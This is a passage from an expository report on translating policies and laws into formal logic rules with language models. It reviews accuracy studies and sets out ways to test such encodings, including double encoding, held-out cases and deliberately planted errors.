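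| Setup | Rules written | Full matches | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, one extract at a time | 57 | 36 | 63% | 69% |
| GPT-4o, one extract at a time | 47 | 32 | 68% | 62% |
| GPT-4o, all extracts at once | 36 | 29 | 81% | 56% |
| GPT-4o, trained on 44 other extracts | 45 | 36 | 80% | 69% |

The best precision was 80.56% and the best recall 69.23%, but no setup achieved both. The trained version of GPT-4o came closest. For every 100 rules that experts would write, it would write about 87, of which 69 would match the experts' rules. The true accuracy is probably somewhat higher, because the comparison counted valid rules as errors if the experts had left them out. For example, some models encoded a provision in the code that the experts had omitted, which gives extra information rights to customers who ask for urgent treatment.

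Cross-references caused a more serious problem. One clause allows a company to close a complaint if the customer consents or if the company has complied with certain other clauses. The models created an atom for "has complied with clause 8.2.1(c)" but never used it when they encoded clause 8.2.1(c), so the condition could never become true and the permission had no effect. A model encoding the company's policies could similarly make r5 depend on an atom, "deletion_late", that no other rule or database sets. The agent would then never notify a customer, and its log would look normal.

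The models also repeatedly generated different names for the same thing, such as resolveIn15Days and resolvedBy15Days. They produced up to 96 atoms where the experts had used 69. Giving a model the list of atoms it had already used made the results worse, because the model then applied them where they didn't belong.

Horner and colleagues left out priorities between rules because the extracts contained so few. Their results therefore don't show whether a model would find the conflict between r3 and r4, or whether it would leave the priority blank until someone with authority chose it. The newest models they tested, o3 and o4-mini, were released in spring 2025 and are long out of date. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes, though o3 was less precise than the older GPT-4o when given the same prompt.

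### An 81-page policy set

Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya (2026), in *PolicyKG*, worked with five policy documents from the Asian Institute of Technology, totalling 81 pages. Their system split the text into 1,663 sentences and found 443 rules. It labelled each rule as an obligation, a permission or a prohibition, translated it into a logical formula, and converted the formula into a SHACL check. The run took 35 minutes on a consumer graphics card, compared with the 16 to 20 days that a human encoder would need.

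The system labelled 86.9% of the rules correctly. By comparison, a program that labelled every rule an obligation would have been right 69.5% of the time, because 69.5% of the rules were obligations. The system was weakest on permissions, mislabelling 26 of the 75, 22 of them as obligations. If it mislabelled r3 as an obligation, the agent would have to refund every purchase.

Of the 443 rules, 351 (79.2%) became well-formed formulas. The rest were mostly long sentences with several parts, which the system converted into SHACL without the intermediate formula. Kaewsawee and colleagues tested how the finished checks behaved for only 69 of the rules, and the F1 score was .866.

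The system recorded only 12 cases of one rule overriding another. The policies may contain few exceptions, or the system may have missed most of them. The system stores these overrides as notes for a later program to use, and none of the accuracy figures covers them, even though they are the part that matters most for r1 to r5.

On 200 clauses from lease contracts, the average F1 across rule types fell from .810 to .370, and for permissions alone it was .038. Kaewsawee and colleagues blame the phrase "shall be entitled to", which grants a permission but contains "shall", a word that usually signals an obligation. This is plausible, but a simple classifier that they seem to have retrained on the leases did no better, at .360, so the leases may be difficult for other reasons too. Either way, a company shouldn't rely on an accuracy figure from someone else's documents.

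They used Mistral 7B, a small model that was already old in 2026, and a larger one might have read the leases correctly. Their finding about vocabulary will probably last longer. On 15 rules from European data protection law, the system used the standard name for a property only once without a fixed list, and 11 times when it had to choose from one. People had prepared that list for the subject, whereas the list that failed in Horner's test contained names the model had already made up. The copyright coders also agreed far more once they had a shared list. A company should therefore have its policy owners approve a glossary of atoms before it uses a model.

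### Other tests of automatic encoding

In *Executable Governance for AI*, Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025) took a less formal approach. Their system fills in a form for each rule, mostly in plain English, with fields such as who must act, under what conditions and with what exceptions. It extracted 427 distinct rules from sources including the EU's AI Act, the US health privacy rule and Microsoft's standard for responsible AI.

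According to the abstract, these rules closely match human ones. The system was fairly good at finding the passages that contained rules, with F1 scores between .75 and .84. But when Datla and colleagues compared the contents of its forms with those of forms filled in by people, the average similarity for each document was only .24 to .30 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5-mini had the best score in a separate comparison of models, at .39. The system doesn't fully explain the low scores, since people also agreed less about the contents than about which passages contained rules, but finding r4 is still much easier than correctly recording when it applies.

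Datla and colleagues put the cost at about $20 and estimate that an experienced person needs 5 to 8 minutes per rule. At that speed, someone could process the 443 university rules in 5 to 7 days. This is far less than an estimate based on the page rate, probably because filling in a form is easier than writing logic.

Results for tax law seem more encouraging. Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025), in *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, built a benchmark from published statutes and their Catala translations, and concluded that automating the translation looks feasible. Catala suits this kind of test because its files already pair the law with its code, which gives a model examples to learn from. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Financial Reasoning* (2025) uses an older collection of tax statutes and cases for which a handwritten Prolog program answers every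 question correctly. A wrong encoding of a tax rule often produces a wrong number, which is easier to notice than a permission mislabelled as a duty.

### Whether full formalization is realistic

Some clauses have no single correct encoding, so better models won't remove every difficulty. The financial law that Burdon and colleagues encoded requires companies to describe the target market for each product. The description must make it "reasonable to conclude" that a buyer is "likely" to be in that market. The coders could turn these words into atoms, but the result was of little use in a business system, which cannot determine when the atoms are true. Words like "reasonable" are open-textured, meaning nobody can list in advance all the cases they cover. The law's definition of "target market" didn't help, because it refers to another section that relies on the ordinary meaning of the term.

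Even clear words can form ambiguous sentences. Burdon and colleagues mention a two-sentence provision in which researchers found 48 possible readings, all arising from the sentence structure. An encoder has to choose one reading, often without noticing the others.

There may also be no authoritative answer to check an encoding against. Horner and colleagues point out that only a court can settle what a law means, and only for the provisions that come before it. The experts' 52 rules are one interpretation of the telecommunications code, so a model that matched all of them could still be wrong about what the code means.

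A company encoding its own policies has an advantage over people encoding law, because it can decide what the policies mean. In the project that Burdon and colleagues describe, the coders listed the ambiguous provisions, the researchers gathered background material on each, and their commercial partner, Realta Logic, decided how to encode them, although it had no authority over the meaning of the law. The fraud team has authority over r4, so its answer about the date of the flag settles the matter. But if r1 exists to satisfy a privacy statute, a regulator may disagree with the company about what counts as deletion.

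The company can also encode only some of its clauses. Datla and colleagues' system classified 58.8% of its rules as testable, ranging from a third for the AI Act to 85.7% for the health privacy rule. In a small trial, the team used three of the health privacy rules to check an assistant's replies automatically. The share of replies that broke a rule fell from 34% to 5% over 60 prompts, two-thirds of which were designed to get around the rules. A language model judged the replies, so the exact figures are uncertain, but even a partial encoding can evidently be useful.

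Clause r1 is easy to encode because it gives a number of days, but r2 depends on what counts as a legal dispute. An agent with only r1 would delete evidence. The company should therefore encode each clause together with everything that can conflict with it, or make the agent stop whenever a clause outside the encoding might apply.

People can decide whether a vague term applies. If a lawyer decides whether an angry e-mail amounts to a "legal dispute" and enters the hold in the register, nobody has to define the term in logic. The atom "hold" then means only that the register contains an entry. Similarly, if a policy allowed refunds in "exceptional circumstances", the agent could ask an employee whether the circumstances qualify and record the answer as a fact, with the employee's name.

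These replies seem good enough for an agent that handles refunds and deletions. They are weaker for a long rulebook made up mostly of principles, because the agent would have to refer so many cases to people that the encoding would save little work. A company can estimate the share of referrals in advance by counting how many of a hundred past cases depended on the meaning of a vague term.

### Testing an encoding

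A reviewer can start with a mechanical check that needs no legal knowledge. For every atom in a rule's conditions, a program looks for another rule that concludes it or a database that supplies it. If it finds neither, the rule can never apply. This check would have caught the broken cross-references in the telecommunications code.

Double encoding tests the interpretation of the clauses. Two people encode the same clauses separately, using the same glossary, and a program runs both versions on the same cases. The reviewer compares the decisions and ignores differences in how the rules look. For example, if the two encoders read the date of the flag in r4 differently, their rules agree on most refunds but disagree when the flag came a week after the purchase. The reviewer takes that case to the fraud team. This method won't reveal a wrong assumption that both encoders share, so at least one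 of them should be new to the company's habits.

If a language model is one of the encoders, the reviewer can also reword a clause without changing its meaning and see whether the rule changes. Datla and colleagues include such a check. Replacing "may refund" with "is entitled to refund" would be a good test, given the result on leases.

Held-out cases are past decisions that the encoders haven't seen. The policy owners should write down the right answer to each before anyone runs the program, so that its output doesn't influence their answers. If the encoding gets all n randomly chosen cases right, one can be 95% confident that its error rate on such cases is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 60 cases the limit is about 5%, and for 300 it is about 1%. Kaewsawee and colleagues use the same formula for a different question, whether any of their 443 rules needed a more powerful logic.

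A random sample will contain few conflicts, since most customers who want a refund don't have a flagged account. An encoding that reverses the priority between r3 and r4 could pass 60 ordinary cases without an error. The reviewer therefore needs a second set of cases in which two or more clauses apply, and should report its results separately.

To find out whether the cases are good enough, the reviewer can damage a copy of the encoding on purpose and run them again:

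| Planted error | Case that should reveal it |
|---|---|
| r4 > r3 reversed | Refund on a flagged account |
| "May" in r3 encoded as a duty | Purchase for which the customer wants an exchange |
| r2 left out | Deletion request for a record under hold |
| Condition of r5 misspelled | Record not deleted by the deadline |

If every test case still gives the expected answer after one of these changes, the set would not detect a real mistake of the same kind.

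Planted conflicts test the search for contradictions in the same way. Before encoding starts, someone outside the team adds contradictory clauses to a copy of the policies and keeps a list of them. These should range from obvious conflicts, like a second deadline for deletion, to ones that depend on a definition or arise only when three clauses are read together. If the team finds 15 of 20 planted conflicts, it has probably missed about a quarter of the real ones too, assuming they are equally hard to spot. Datla and colleagues similarly mixed items with known answers into 5% of their human annotators' assignments to see whether the quality of the work changed over time.
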